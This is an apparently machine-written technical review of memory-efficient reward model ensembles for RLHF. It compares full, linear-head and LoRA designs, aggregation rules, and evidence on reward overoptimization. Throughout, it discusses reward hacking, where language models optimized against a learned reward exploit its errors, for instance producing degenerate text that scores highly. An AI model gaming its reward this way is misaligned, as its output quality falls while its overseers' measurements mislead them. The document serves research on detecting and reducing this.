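# Efficient reward model ensembles: one shared backbone with linear or LoRA heads

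## How reward model ensembles work and how sharing a backbone makes them cheaper

A reward model ensemble is a set of reward models that score the same text, together with a rule for combining their scores into one. A reward model is a neural network that scores a response to a prompt with a single number, higher for responses that people would prefer. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for fitting language models to human preferences. Every reward model makes errors, and training a language model to score highly tends to make it produce responses that the reward model overrates. Combining several reward models reduces this problem. But each is usually a large language model, so loading several at once takes a lot of memory. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang,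 Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes two designs that need less memory because their members share nearly all their weights.

### From comparisons to a score

RLHF usually has three steps. Developers first finetune a pretrained language model on example answers so it follows instructions. They then train a reward model on human judgements, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model.

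The judgements are comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt x and marks the better one, which gives a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. To get from comparisons to scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability of a preference depend on the gap between two scores:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

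Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the dataset. If the model scores the preferred response one point higher, it assigns the annotator's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores that response one point lower, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it. This is harmless for a single model but causes problems when several models' scores are combined.

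The network has two parts, a backbone and a linear head. To make the backbone, developers take a pretrained transformer and remove the layer that predicts the next word. The backbone turns a prompt and response into a vector z, and the head computes the reward as a weighted sum of the entries of z, r = w·z. The head is much smaller than the backbone. For example, the smallest model in *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), usually called the 7B model, has 6.7 billion parameters and produces vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a linear head on top of it needs only 4,096 weights.

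There are two common ways to use the finished reward model. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model alone: it generates n responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger n means harder optimization, and researchers express how hard with the KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far the selected outputs have moved from those of the starting model. For best-of-n it is at most

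KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Zhang and colleagues used n = 50, 100 and 200, which correspond to about 2.9, 3.6 and 4.3 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, though much of the literature treats it as an equality. For example, if a model has just two possible outputs, each with probability one half, the true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the model is very unlikely to produce the same response twice among the n samples.

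Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, changes the language model's weights instead. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes a small update that raises the expected score, over and over. To keep the model from wandering too far, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward:

R(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_init(y|x)],

where π is the language model under training, π_init is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the trained model's responses, the log ratio is the KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.02. Note that PPO needs a score for every fresh response, so the reward model, or the whole ensemble, has to be available throughout training.

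### Overoptimization, and why several models may be safer than one

Overoptimization, also called reward hacking, is the stage at which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. The standard measurement comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human labels are costly, Gao et al. used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judgement to label the comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimized against the smaller models while tracking the gold score. Under best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and the coefficients α and β (a different β from PPO's) varied with the size of the learned reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. The gold score also rose and fell under PPO, but PPO used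 far more KL for the same amount of optimization, so equal KL values do not indicate equal optimization under the two methods.

More preference data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 extra nats. This leaves room for methods, such as ensembling, that get more out of the same comparisons.

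A simple case analysed by Gao and colleagues shows why an ensemble can help. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Picking a response for its high score then selects partly for quality and partly for noise that happens to be high. The share of the excess score that comes from the true reward is Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)), which is half when the variances are equal. Averaging three reward models whose noise terms are independent of one another cuts the noise variance to a third and raises that share to three quarters.

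The argument holds only if the members' errors are independent, and members that share a backbone may be too similar for that. Gao and colleagues also point out that in this simple case the true reward never falls as the learned reward rises, but only lags behind it. Since they did observe a fall, other kinds of error must be at work, for instance on responses unlike anything in the training data. Besides averaging its members' scores, an ensemble can flag such responses, because models that agree on familiar responses may err in different directions on unfamiliar ones and so give widely different scores. Zhang and colleagues take this idea from offline reinforcement learning, where researchers routinely estimate rewards conservatively when they are uncertain.

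### Three designs and how to train them

Let M be the number of parameters in the backbone, L the number in a linear head, A the number in an adapter, and k the number of ensemble members. Zhang and colleagues used k = 3 throughout.

A full ensemble of k reward models has k(M + L) parameters, where M is the number of parameters in the backbone and L is the number in the head. For each member, the developer copies the pretrained backbone, attaches a head with random weights, and trains both on the preference data, independently of the other members. The members differ because of their random seeds. In the full ensembles of *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), the seed set the head's initial weights and the order of the training examples.

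The linear-layer ensemble attaches k heads to one backbone, for a total of M + kL parameters, where M is the size of the backbone and L is the size of each head. The heads start from different random weights and train at the same time as the backbone. Every head's loss therefore affects the same backbone weights, and the single vector z that the backbone produces must work for all the heads.

The idea of sharing a backbone is older than reward modelling and is also used outside it. *probly* (2026) lists a version that trains only the heads under the name "subensemble". *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) likewise froze a Gemma-2B backbone after partial training and trained ten reward heads on it, with 2,048 trainable parameters per head, or 20,480 in total. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) is closer to Zhang and colleagues'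 approach because it trains the language model, an 8-billion-parameter backbone, together with its 20 heads, each a small neural network. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, found that heads on a frozen backbone did significantly better if the backbone had already gone through reward training.

The LoRA-based ensemble lets each member alter the backbone a little. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a finetuning method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to avoid storing a full copy of a model for every task. It freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices:

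W′ = W + A₁A₂.

If W is a d₁ by d₂ matrix, A₁ is d₁ by r and A₂ is r by d₂, where the rank r is much smaller than d₁ or d₂. Together, A₁ and A₂ have r(d₁ + d₂) entries, while a full correction to W would have d₁d₂. Hu and colleagues initialize A₁ to zero and A₂ to random values, so the correction starts at zero and the adapted model is initially identical to the frozen one. With an adapter and a head for each member, the ensemble has M + kL + kA parameters.

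The LoRA ensemble is trained in two stages. In the first, Zhang and colleagues attach k linear heads to the backbone and train everything, as for a linear-layer ensemble, but on only part of the preference data. In the second, they freeze the backbone and, for each member in turn, train a new adapter together with that member's head on the remaining data. Although the method is meant to avoid full finetuning, they include the first stage because adapters alone did not perform well. They attribute this to the starting transformer, a 7B Llama finetuned only to follow instructions, which had no training in reward prediction. The first stage turns it into a reward model, and the adapters then supply corrections for each member.

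The LoRA-based ensemble used AlpacaFarm's two preference datasets in sequence, first "noisy multi preference" for the shared stage and then "human preference" for the adapters. It also used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for LoRA training, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁶ for ordinary reward training. Any difference in results between this ensemble and the others could therefore come from the adapters, or partly from the order of the data and the training settings.

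### Memory and computation

At 16 bits, each weight takes two bytes, so one Llama backbone of 6.7 billion parameters takes about 13.4 GB of memory, and a full ensemble of three takes about 40 GB. A linear-layer ensemble of three shares one backbone, so it takes about 13.4 GB plus 25 kilobytes for its three heads of 4,096 weights each.

Zhang and colleagues don't report the rank they used for the LoRA-based ensemble, so this estimate assumes rank 8, the value in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023). It also assumes adapters on the query and value matrices of the attention mechanism, as in most of Hu and colleagues' experiments. Llama's 32 layers have 64 such matrices, each 4,096 by 4,096. An adapter for one matrix has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 parameters, which makes about 4.2 million per member and 25 megabytes for three members. Even at rank 64, the adapters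 for three members would take only 200 megabytes, about 1.5% of the backbone.

| Design | Parameters | Weights for k = 3 | Backbone passes per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | k(M + L) | about 40 GB | 3 |
| Linear-layer ensemble | M + kL | 13.4 GB + 25 KB | 1 |
| LoRA-based ensemble (rank 8) | M + kL + kA | 13.4 GB + 25 MB | 3 |

These figures cover stored weights only. Training takes much more memory, because the usual optimizers keep running averages of the gradient and its square for every parameter they update. LoRA normally avoids most of this extra memory, but here it does so only in the second stage, because the first stage updates the whole backbone. Peak training memory is therefore about the same for LoRA-based and linear-layer ensembles. Both take fewer resources to train than the full ensemble because they finetune one backbone instead of k.

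The two shared-backbone designs differ in the last column of the table. Linear heads all take the same vector z as input, so one pass through the backbone yields every member's score, with only a few thousand additional multiplications. Adapters act inside the backbone, so each member has its own hidden states from the first adapted layer onward, and members can't share any computation after that point. With three members, scoring 200 responses to a single prompt takes 200 backbone passes with linear heads and 600 with either adapters or separate models.

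A developer can run those passes in two ways. The first is to fold an adapter into the weights by computing W + A₁A₂ once, which removes any delay from the adapter itself but leaves a network that serves only one member at a time. The second is to keep the adapters separate and put several copies of each response in one batch, with each copy going through a different adapter. Hu and colleagues mention this second option for cases where speed is not critical. Either way, the arithmetic roughly triples. *RewardUQ* used models of up to 32 billion parameters but limited LoRA ensembles to 4 billion because of their computing needs.

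LoRA-based ensembles save memory but do little to reduce scoring time. The memory savings can still determine whether PPO with an ensemble is feasible, because the reward models have to fit in memory alongside the language model being trained. Zhang and colleagues could not run PPO with a full ensemble.

### Turning several scores into one

Suppose three members score two responses to the same prompt. Response A gets 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, and response B gets 4.0, 2.0 and 0.9. The first member scores B far above A, the second slightly below, and the third far below.

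Zhang and colleagues considered the mean of the scores and the lower confidence bound (LCB). The LCB is the mean minus β times the standard deviation, where β is the weight on disagreement. Two more rules come from Coste and colleagues, the minimum score and the mean minus λ times the variance. With β and λ both set to 0.5, the rules give the following results.

| Rule | Response A | Response B | Choice |
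|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.30 | B |
| Minimum | 1.90 | 0.90 | A |
| LCB, β = 0.5 | 1.96 | 1.66 | A |
| Mean minus variance, λ = 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.48 | A |

The mean picks B because of a single high score. If that score is an error, best-of-n will return the bad response and PPO will train the language model to produce more like it. Coste and colleagues object to the mean because one member's overestimate can be enough to cause this. With the minimum, one overly low score can rule out a good response, but there is no weight to tune. LCB and mean minus variance lie in between, and which response they pick depends on the weight. In this example, LCB switches to B once β drops below about 0.25. Mean minus variance is also sensitive to the scale of the scores, because variance grows with their square. Doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the penalty, so a λ that suits one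 set of reward models may be far too strong or too weak for another.

In a linear-layer ensemble, averaging the scores of three heads gives the same result as using one head with their averaged weights, because each head computes w_i·z from the same z. Any gain over a single reward model under the mean rule must therefore come from training, either because several heads shape the backbone differently than one would, or because averaging cancels some of the randomness in their starting weights. This equivalence does not hold for adapters, whose effects pass through nonlinear layers before reaching the head, or for the other three rules, which need the separate scores.

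Those three rules share a weakness that comes from the Bradley-Terry loss. The loss fixes scores only up to an added constant, so two members can agree on every comparison and still give scores several points apart. In the earlier example, subtracting 3 from both of the first member's scores changes neither its preference between the two responses nor its training loss. A now has scores of −1.0, 2.1 and 1.9, and B has 1.0, 2.0 and 0.9. The mean still prefers B by 0.3. The minimum, which preferred A, now prefers B by 0.9 to −1.0, and LCB also switches to B, by 1.05 to 0.29.

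Centring the scores before comparing them corrects for differences in offset between reward models. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model so that the starting language model's average reward was zero. *RewardUQ* adds a term to the training loss that pulls each member's scores toward zero, and warns that practitioners often overlook the problem. The loss that Zhang and colleagues give has no such term. Differences in offset would not change how their mean scores rank responses, but could register as disagreement in their LCB scores.

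## What Zhang et al. found when GPT-4 judged the outputs

Zhang and colleagues optimized the same language model against a single reward model and against each kind of ensemble, then had GPT-4 judge the responses. GPT-4 preferred the responses from models optimized against ensembles. It is less clear from the experiment which ensemble is best, or whether the improvement came from reducing overoptimization.

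### The experiment

Zhang and colleagues took nearly all their materials from AlpacaFarm, a collection of models, data and evaluation tools that Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) released for studying how language models learn from feedback. They built their reward models from AlpacaFarm's SFT10k, a 7B Llama finetuned on 10,000 example answers, and also used SFT10k to generate the responses.

Zhang and colleagues trained the reward models on two sets of preference labels, one from crowdworkers and one simulated with added noise. Both sets cover responses that SFT10k wrote to the same 10,000 instructions. For the noisy set, Dubois and colleagues simulated 13 annotators by prompting GPT-4, ChatGPT and Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, in different ways, and then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They added the flips because without them best-of-n kept improving as n grew, whereas with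 human labels the win rate eventually fell. A quarter was the smallest share they tried that reproduced the fall, so the noisy set was built to cause overoptimization. All members of an ensemble learn from the same flipped labels, and averaging can cancel only the part of the resulting error that differs between members.

Zhang and colleagues repeated each best-of-n experiment with 10 random seeds. For PPO they used 5 seeds and evaluated the model every 100 training steps. Their KL coefficient was 0.02, the value Dubois and colleagues chose for PPO with human labels (they used 0.002 with simulated labels). Responses could be at most 300 tokens long.

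GPT-4 judged the responses on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. For each one, GPT-4 compares the model's response with one from a fixed baseline, here a GPT-3 model. The win rate is how often GPT-4 prefers the model's response. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. In one, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 scores each answer out of 10. Zhang and colleagues used MT-Bench only for the PPO models, at the last checkpoint.

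### Results

On AlpacaEval, ensembles had consistently higher win rates than a single reward model under both best-of-n and PPO. Zhang et al. show the win rates only in plots, so the size of the advantage is hard to state exactly. The full and LoRA-based ensembles did best under best-of-n. The LoRA-based ensemble also did best under PPO, but memory limits ruled out testing a full ensemble there.

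The best-of-n result suggests that one backbone with three small adapters can do about as well as three separate backbones. This matters most to developers who are short of memory.

The LoRA-based ensemble also scored highest on MT-Bench, where the other two rows are nearly tied:

| Ensemble | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ens. of Single" | 4.70 ± 0.12 | 3.63 ± 0.22 | 4.16 ± 0.14 |
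| Linear-layer | 4.73 ± 0.22 | 3.67 ± 0.19 | 4.20 ± 0.10 |
| LoRA-based | 4.86 ± 0.09 | 3.84 ± 0.21 | 4.35 ± 0.12 |

All these results use the mean of the members' scores. Zhang and colleagues also tried the lower confidence bound, which subtracts a penalty for disagreement, with several penalty weights. It did no better than the mean, and they call the differences insignificant. They tested it only on the linear-layer and LoRA-based ensembles. The result might have been different for the full ensemble, whose members share no finetuned weights and so can disagree the most.

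### How well the results separate the designs

The first row of the MT-Bench table, "ensemble of single reward models," conflicts with the rest of the paper. Zhang and colleagues use that name for the full ensemble, which they say they could not run with PPO, yet they write that the table covers PPO-trained models. The conflict appears in both the first and third versions of the paper, and they don't explain it in either. Without an explanation, the row can't be used as evidence about full ensembles.

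The table also has no row for a single reward model or for SFT10k before PPO, so it can't show whether ensembles, or even PPO itself, improved the MT-Bench score. For comparison, Zheng and colleagues reported 2.74 for the original LLaMA-7B, 4.54 for Alpaca-7B (which was fine-tuned only on example answers), and 8.99 for GPT-4. All three of Zhang and colleagues' averages are below Alpaca-7B's, although scores from separate studies are only roughly comparable.

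The LoRA-based ensemble's average MT-Bench score is 0.15 higher than the linear-layer ensemble's. Zhang and colleagues don't define the ± in the table. If it is a standard error, like the shading in their win-rate plots, the combined standard error of the two averages is √(0.12² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.16, and the gap could easily be chance. If it is the standard deviation across five runs, the gap is about 2.1 combined standard errors, still slightly short of the usual 5% significance threshold with so few runs. The LoRA-based ensemble leads on both turns and on AlpacaEval, so the ranking may well be right, but the MT-Bench scores add little evidence for it.

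Even a reliable lead might come from the order of the data rather than from the adapters, which were trained last and only on the human labels. Those labels were more consistent than the noisy ones. Dubois and colleagues found that one annotation differed from the majority of three others at a rate of 0.35 for humans and 0.43 for the noisy simulated annotators. Finishing on the more consistent labels could help any reward model. A linear-layer ensemble trained in the same two stages without adapters would separate the two explanations, but Zhang and colleagues do not report one.

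The linear-layer ensemble's advantage over a single reward model is harder to explain. Averaging its heads' scores is equivalent to using a single head, so any real gain must have arisen during training, and Zhang and colleagues don't investigate how. If the gain is real, developers could get it without extra computation at inference by training three heads and averaging their weights into one.

### How far to trust GPT-4's verdicts

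Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, leaving out ties, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. Agreement rose from about 70% when the two models were closely matched to close to 100% when one was far better. Models that differ only in the reward model behind them are likely to be closely matched. Zheng and colleagues warn that scoring answers one at a time, as MT-Bench does, may miss subtle differences that a direct comparison would catch.

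Newer judges have not improved much on that level. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 of them in *Reliability without Validity* and found 79% to 85% raw agreement with humans on MT-Bench. They prefer Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. A judge with 85% raw agreement has a kappa of only about 0.48. The correction for chance probably explains only part of the drop, because 85% agreement on two equally common verdicts would give a kappa of 0.70. Ties may also contribute, since they are hard to judge and the raw figure leaves out comparisons that humans called ties.

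Random mistakes by the judge would shrink a real advantage for ensembles, not create a false one. Suppose GPT-4 picks the response that humans prefer 70% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to which method wrote the response. A true gap of 10 points between two win rates then shrinks to 4 points. Position bias, the tendency to favour whichever response comes first, has much the same effect in AlpacaFarm's evaluation because the order is randomized. With 805 instructions, the standard error of one win rate is about 1.7 points. Extra seeds do not reduce the part of that error that comes from the choice of instructions, but this part matters less in comparisons between methods, since they all answer the same instructions.

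Systematic preferences are a bigger concern, above all a preference for length. SFT10k's responses averaged 278 characters, and the average rose to 565 when Dubois and colleagues picked the best of 16 with a reward model trained on human labels. Their simulated annotators chose the longer response 64% of the time and humans did so 62% of the time, so some of this preference reflects what people like. But a model can exploit it. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that one version of GPT-4 had an AlpacaEval win rate of 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked to be detailed. To correct for this, they fitted a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length difference to zero. The corrected win rates were 41.9% and 51.6%.

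This correction came out after the first version of Zhang and colleagues' paper. They report neither length-corrected win rates nor response lengths, so the ensembles might have won partly by favouring longer answers, although the 300-token cap limits this effect. The ensembles might also have reduced the reward for padding and won anyway. Length may be less of a problem with current judges. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of the 21 judges they tested, but these did not include the original GPT-4.

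GPT-4 also produced some of the training labels, since five of the 13 simulated annotators ran on it. LLM judges tend to favour models that learned from them. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Mistral-7B on data from GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5, then had both GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 judge the results. They measured how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. The excess was 23.6% when the students had imitated the judge's responses, but only 5.2% when they had learned from its preferences between other responses, which is closer to what Zhang and colleagues did. All of Zhang and colleagues' reward models learned from the same labels, so the effect should raise every win rate. It would favour ensembles only if they learned GPT-4's preferences more accurately than a single reward model did.

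A second judge would have helped to test for such effects. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that language model judges agreed with themselves 86% of the time when asked again, but with each other only 76% of the time.

AlpacaFarm gives reasons both to expect and to doubt that these gains would carry over to human judges. Across eleven systems, the ranking in simulation almost matched the ranking with human labels and human judges, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But those systems ranged from an untuned Llama to GPT-4, and most were much further apart than two ensembles are likely to be. PPO training on the noisy simulated labels raised SFT10k's win rate with the simulated judges from 36.7% to 46.8%, but human judges gave the trained model 43%, against 44% for SFT10k itself. With human labels, PPO reached 55% with human judges. Zhang and colleagues used both human and simulated labels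 and had no human judges, so their improvement could be mostly real or mostly limited to GPT-4's judgments.

### Whether the ensembles reduced overoptimization

Ensembles could raise win rates by reducing overoptimization, or simply by being more accurate at every level of optimization, including levels too low for any reward hacking. Telling these explanations apart requires tracking the learned reward and the true quality as optimization increases, to see whether they diverge later with an ensemble. Zhang et al. had no gold reward model to stand in for true quality, and they don't plot the learned reward against the win rate.

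AlpacaFarm offers some indirect support for the first explanation. Dubois and colleagues found that best-of-n with a single reward model worked best at around n = 16, or about 1.8 nats of KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues' smallest n was 50, so their single reward model may already have been past its peak. Any decline was probably slight, though, because the win rate in AlpacaFarm with human labels and human judges fell only from 51% at n = 16 to 50.7% at n = 1,024. Results for n = 4 or n = 16 would have helped test the explanation, because an ensemble that helps only by preventing overoptimization should have little advantage at those values.

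The upper end of the range is also low. At n = 200, the KL divergence is at most about 4.3 nats, whereas Coste and colleagues went up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats. Zhang and colleagues may have gone further with PPO, but they don't report the KL divergence those runs reached.

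## Tests against a simulated true reward

Experiments like those of Gao and colleagues can show whether an ensemble delays overoptimization, which GPT-4's verdicts on finished responses can't. These experiments use a larger gold reward model in place of human judges, so researchers can easily plot gold scores at every level of optimization and see where they start to fall while the learned reward keeps rising.

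In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example. They trained a language model for thousands of steps against a small learned reward model, then asked it for an example of a company that gives back to the community. The response named no company and ended in repeated variations on "ensure quality and quality". It scored 7.1 under the learned reward model and −0.9 under the gold model.

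For best-of-n, one batch of N responses per prompt is enough to draw the whole curve. Researchers rank the batch by learned reward, from 1 (lowest) to N (highest). In a random draw of n responses from the batch, the response at rank i is the best one with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the expected gold score for that n. The top-ranked response has weight n/N, so at n = N the estimate for each prompt depends on a single response.

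Most of these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and none optimized a language model with more than about 7 billion parameters. Tests from 2025 and 2026 are less favourable to ensembles.

### Full ensembles

Coste and colleagues optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter language model against ensembles of five reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters each. Their gold model was AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model, which had learned from human preferences. It labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. Human annotators often disagree, so Coste and colleagues made a second version of the dataset with 25% of the labels flipped.

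In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score over that of the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. These percentages depend on where the gold score's zero lies, so they aren't comparable with gains in other studies. The curves' shapes are more informative. With noisy labels, selecting by the mean of the five scores still led to overoptimization, but selecting by the minimum or the mean minus variance did not.

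Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. The two conservative rules therefore allowed a much weaker KL penalty, which leaves the language model freer to improve.

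Coste and colleagues also varied the size of the reward models and the amount of training data. Ensembles still helped when each member had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the language model. Ensembling therefore added to the gains from larger reward models and more data.

Results were less encouraging in a later test, where most existing methods still overoptimized, including ensembles of four reward models combined by the minimum or with a variance penalty. The test, reported in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), ran PPO on a 7-billion-parameter language model, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model and learned reward models of 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters. Dai and colleagues argue that all four members can overrate the same unfamiliar response, a problem that *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein,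 Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) had already reported with human preference data.

Dai and colleagues also measured how much less reliable a reward model is on unfamiliar responses. They split responses into two groups: those in which every token was plausible in context, given the reward model's training data, and those with at least one implausible token. The learned reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons in the first group and 58.1% in the second. Guessing would give 50%. The second group grew as training went on.

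The two studies may not conflict. Dai and colleagues list the KL penalty and the ensembles as separate methods. If they ran the ensembles without the penalty, their result matches what Coste and colleagues saw without it.

### Linear heads

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, tested the linear-layer design with three heads and the minimum rule. They used versions of OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta, for the language model and the reward models, and the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT for the gold model. They ran PPO for 15 epochs to provoke overoptimization and averaged the results over three seeds.

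Averaging the scores of three linear heads would be equivalent to using one linear head. Taking the minimum instead gives each response its lowest score from any head, so the language model gains nothing by exploiting a single head. But the minimum offers little protection if the backbone's output vector misrepresents the response, because all three heads take that vector as input.

With a single reward model, the gold reward rose and then fell. Three heads largely prevented the fall and reached a gold reward similar to that of a full ensemble of three. Ahmed and colleagues show this only as curves, so it is hard to tell how similar the two were.

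Each member of the full ensemble trained for three epochs, while the shared backbone and its heads needed only one. In total, the full ensemble took nine epochs of backbone training and the shared version took one, a much larger saving than the parameter counts suggest. Because the number of epochs differed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a backbone. The extra epochs may have improved the separate models or made them overfit, and training a full ensemble for one epoch would help to tell which.

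Linear heads did better here than in Zhang and colleagues' best-of-n experiments, where they trailed the full and LoRA-based ensembles. The minimum rule may be the reason, although the LCB also penalizes disagreement and didn't help Zhang and colleagues' linear heads. Alternatively, 15 epochs of PPO may have gone further into overoptimization, where a conservative rule has more errors to correct.

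### LoRA adapters and a penalty for disagreement

Yang and colleagues tested a simple LoRA ensemble in their best-of-n experiments. Its members were adapters on a 70-million-parameter model, trained with different seeds and data orders. The experiments used the same gold model as Coste and colleagues and up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Averaging the members' scores clearly beat using a single reward model. This supports Zhang and colleagues' best-of-n result for LoRA-based ensembles, though with a far smaller reward model.

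Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, tested LoRA ensembles under PPO. They start from a weakness in the usual KL penalty, which depends on how much more likely a response has become, not on how bad it is. PPO sometimes samples a poor response that the current model rarely produces. If that response is no more likely than it was at the start of training, the penalty is zero or negative and doesn't offset a reward that is too high.

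The penalty grows slowly if PPO then reinforces the response. With Zhang and colleagues' coefficient of 0.02, a response that has become a thousand times more likely loses only 0.02 × log 1,000 ≈ 0.14 points of reward. A reward model can easily overrate an unfamiliar response by more than that.

Zhai and colleagues therefore subtract a second penalty, based on how much the ensemble members disagree. Their PPO reward is

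r̄ − β₂(u − ū),

where r̄ is the members' mean score, u is their standard deviation and ū is the average of u over earlier responses. Apart from the centring term ū, this is the LCB. They apply the KL penalty separately, as the square of the log ratio, so that it can never turn into a bonus.

The disagreement penalty works only if the members differ, and Zhai and colleagues found that ordinary LoRA members were too alike. Each adapter is a product A₁A₂, where A₂ has r rows. To make the members differ more, the researchers stack all five A₂ matrices into one matrix with 5r rows and try to increase its rank. The rank is at most r if the members are identical, and 5r if all the rows are linearly independent. Maximizing rank directly is computationally intractable, so they maximize the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. They divide it by the Frobenius norm, the square root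 of the sum of the squared entries, so that enlarging the weights has no effect.

For example, if each member's rows have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another, five identical members give a ratio of √r. If the rows are also orthogonal across the five members, the ratio is √(5r), about 2.2 times as large.

But different weights don't guarantee usefully different scores. Zhai and colleagues train the ensemble on the members' mean score rather than giving each member its own loss. If one member scores a response two points too high and another two points too low, the errors cancel and the loss stays the same. So some of the members' disagreement could be arbitrary, even on familiar responses.

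On held-out comparisons, the ensembles were more accurate than a single fully finetuned model when the backbone was Llama2-7B, but hardly so with a much smaller OPT model:

| Reward model | Llama2-7B | OPT-330M |
|---|---|---|
| Single, full finetuning | 0.685 | 0.694 |
| LoRA ensemble | 0.710 | 0.697 |
| Diverse LoRA ensemble | 0.720 | 0.697 |

The Llama2-7B column uses human preferences, while the OPT column comes from a summarization task in which a 6-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels. On that task, using PPO to optimize the mean score led to marked overoptimization across four seeds, even with the diverse ensemble. Adding the disagreement penalty eliminated the overoptimization and raised the gold score, although the learned reward ended up lower.

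Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference between the mean and the LCB. One likely reason is that they used ordinary adapters. In Zhai and colleagues' experiments, disagreement among ordinary adapters rose quickly up to a KL divergence of about 50 nats, but after that it was little help in distinguishing good responses from overoptimized ones. Disagreement among the diversified adapters kept rising gradually. Zhang and colleagues may also have stopped before the mean began to fail, since their best-of-n runs reached at most 4.3 nats.

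### Methods that avoid running an ensemble

A LoRA-based ensemble still needs one backbone pass per member to score each response. Several newer methods aim for similar protection with one pass or slightly more.

AdvPO, from Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimates uncertainty from the backbone's output vector z. (This is a different group from Zhang, Chen and colleagues, who proposed the two shared-backbone ensembles.) The uncertainty of a score is

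U = b√(zᵀM⁻¹z), with M = λI + Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ,

where the sum runs over the responses in the reward model's training data, I is the identity matrix, and b and λ are constants. U is large when z points in a direction that is rare in the training data. With λ = 1, a unit vector in a direction that no training vector shares has an uncertainty of b. If 10,000 training vectors of length 1 point in that direction, its uncertainty is about b/100.

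U also measures how much the score could change if the head's weights moved within a region around their trained values. The method therefore resembles an ensemble of infinitely many linear heads, computed by a formula. AdvPO trains the language model against the least favourable head in that region. It chooses this head for the average response, and Zhang, Ton and colleagues prove that this is less conservative than penalizing each response separately.

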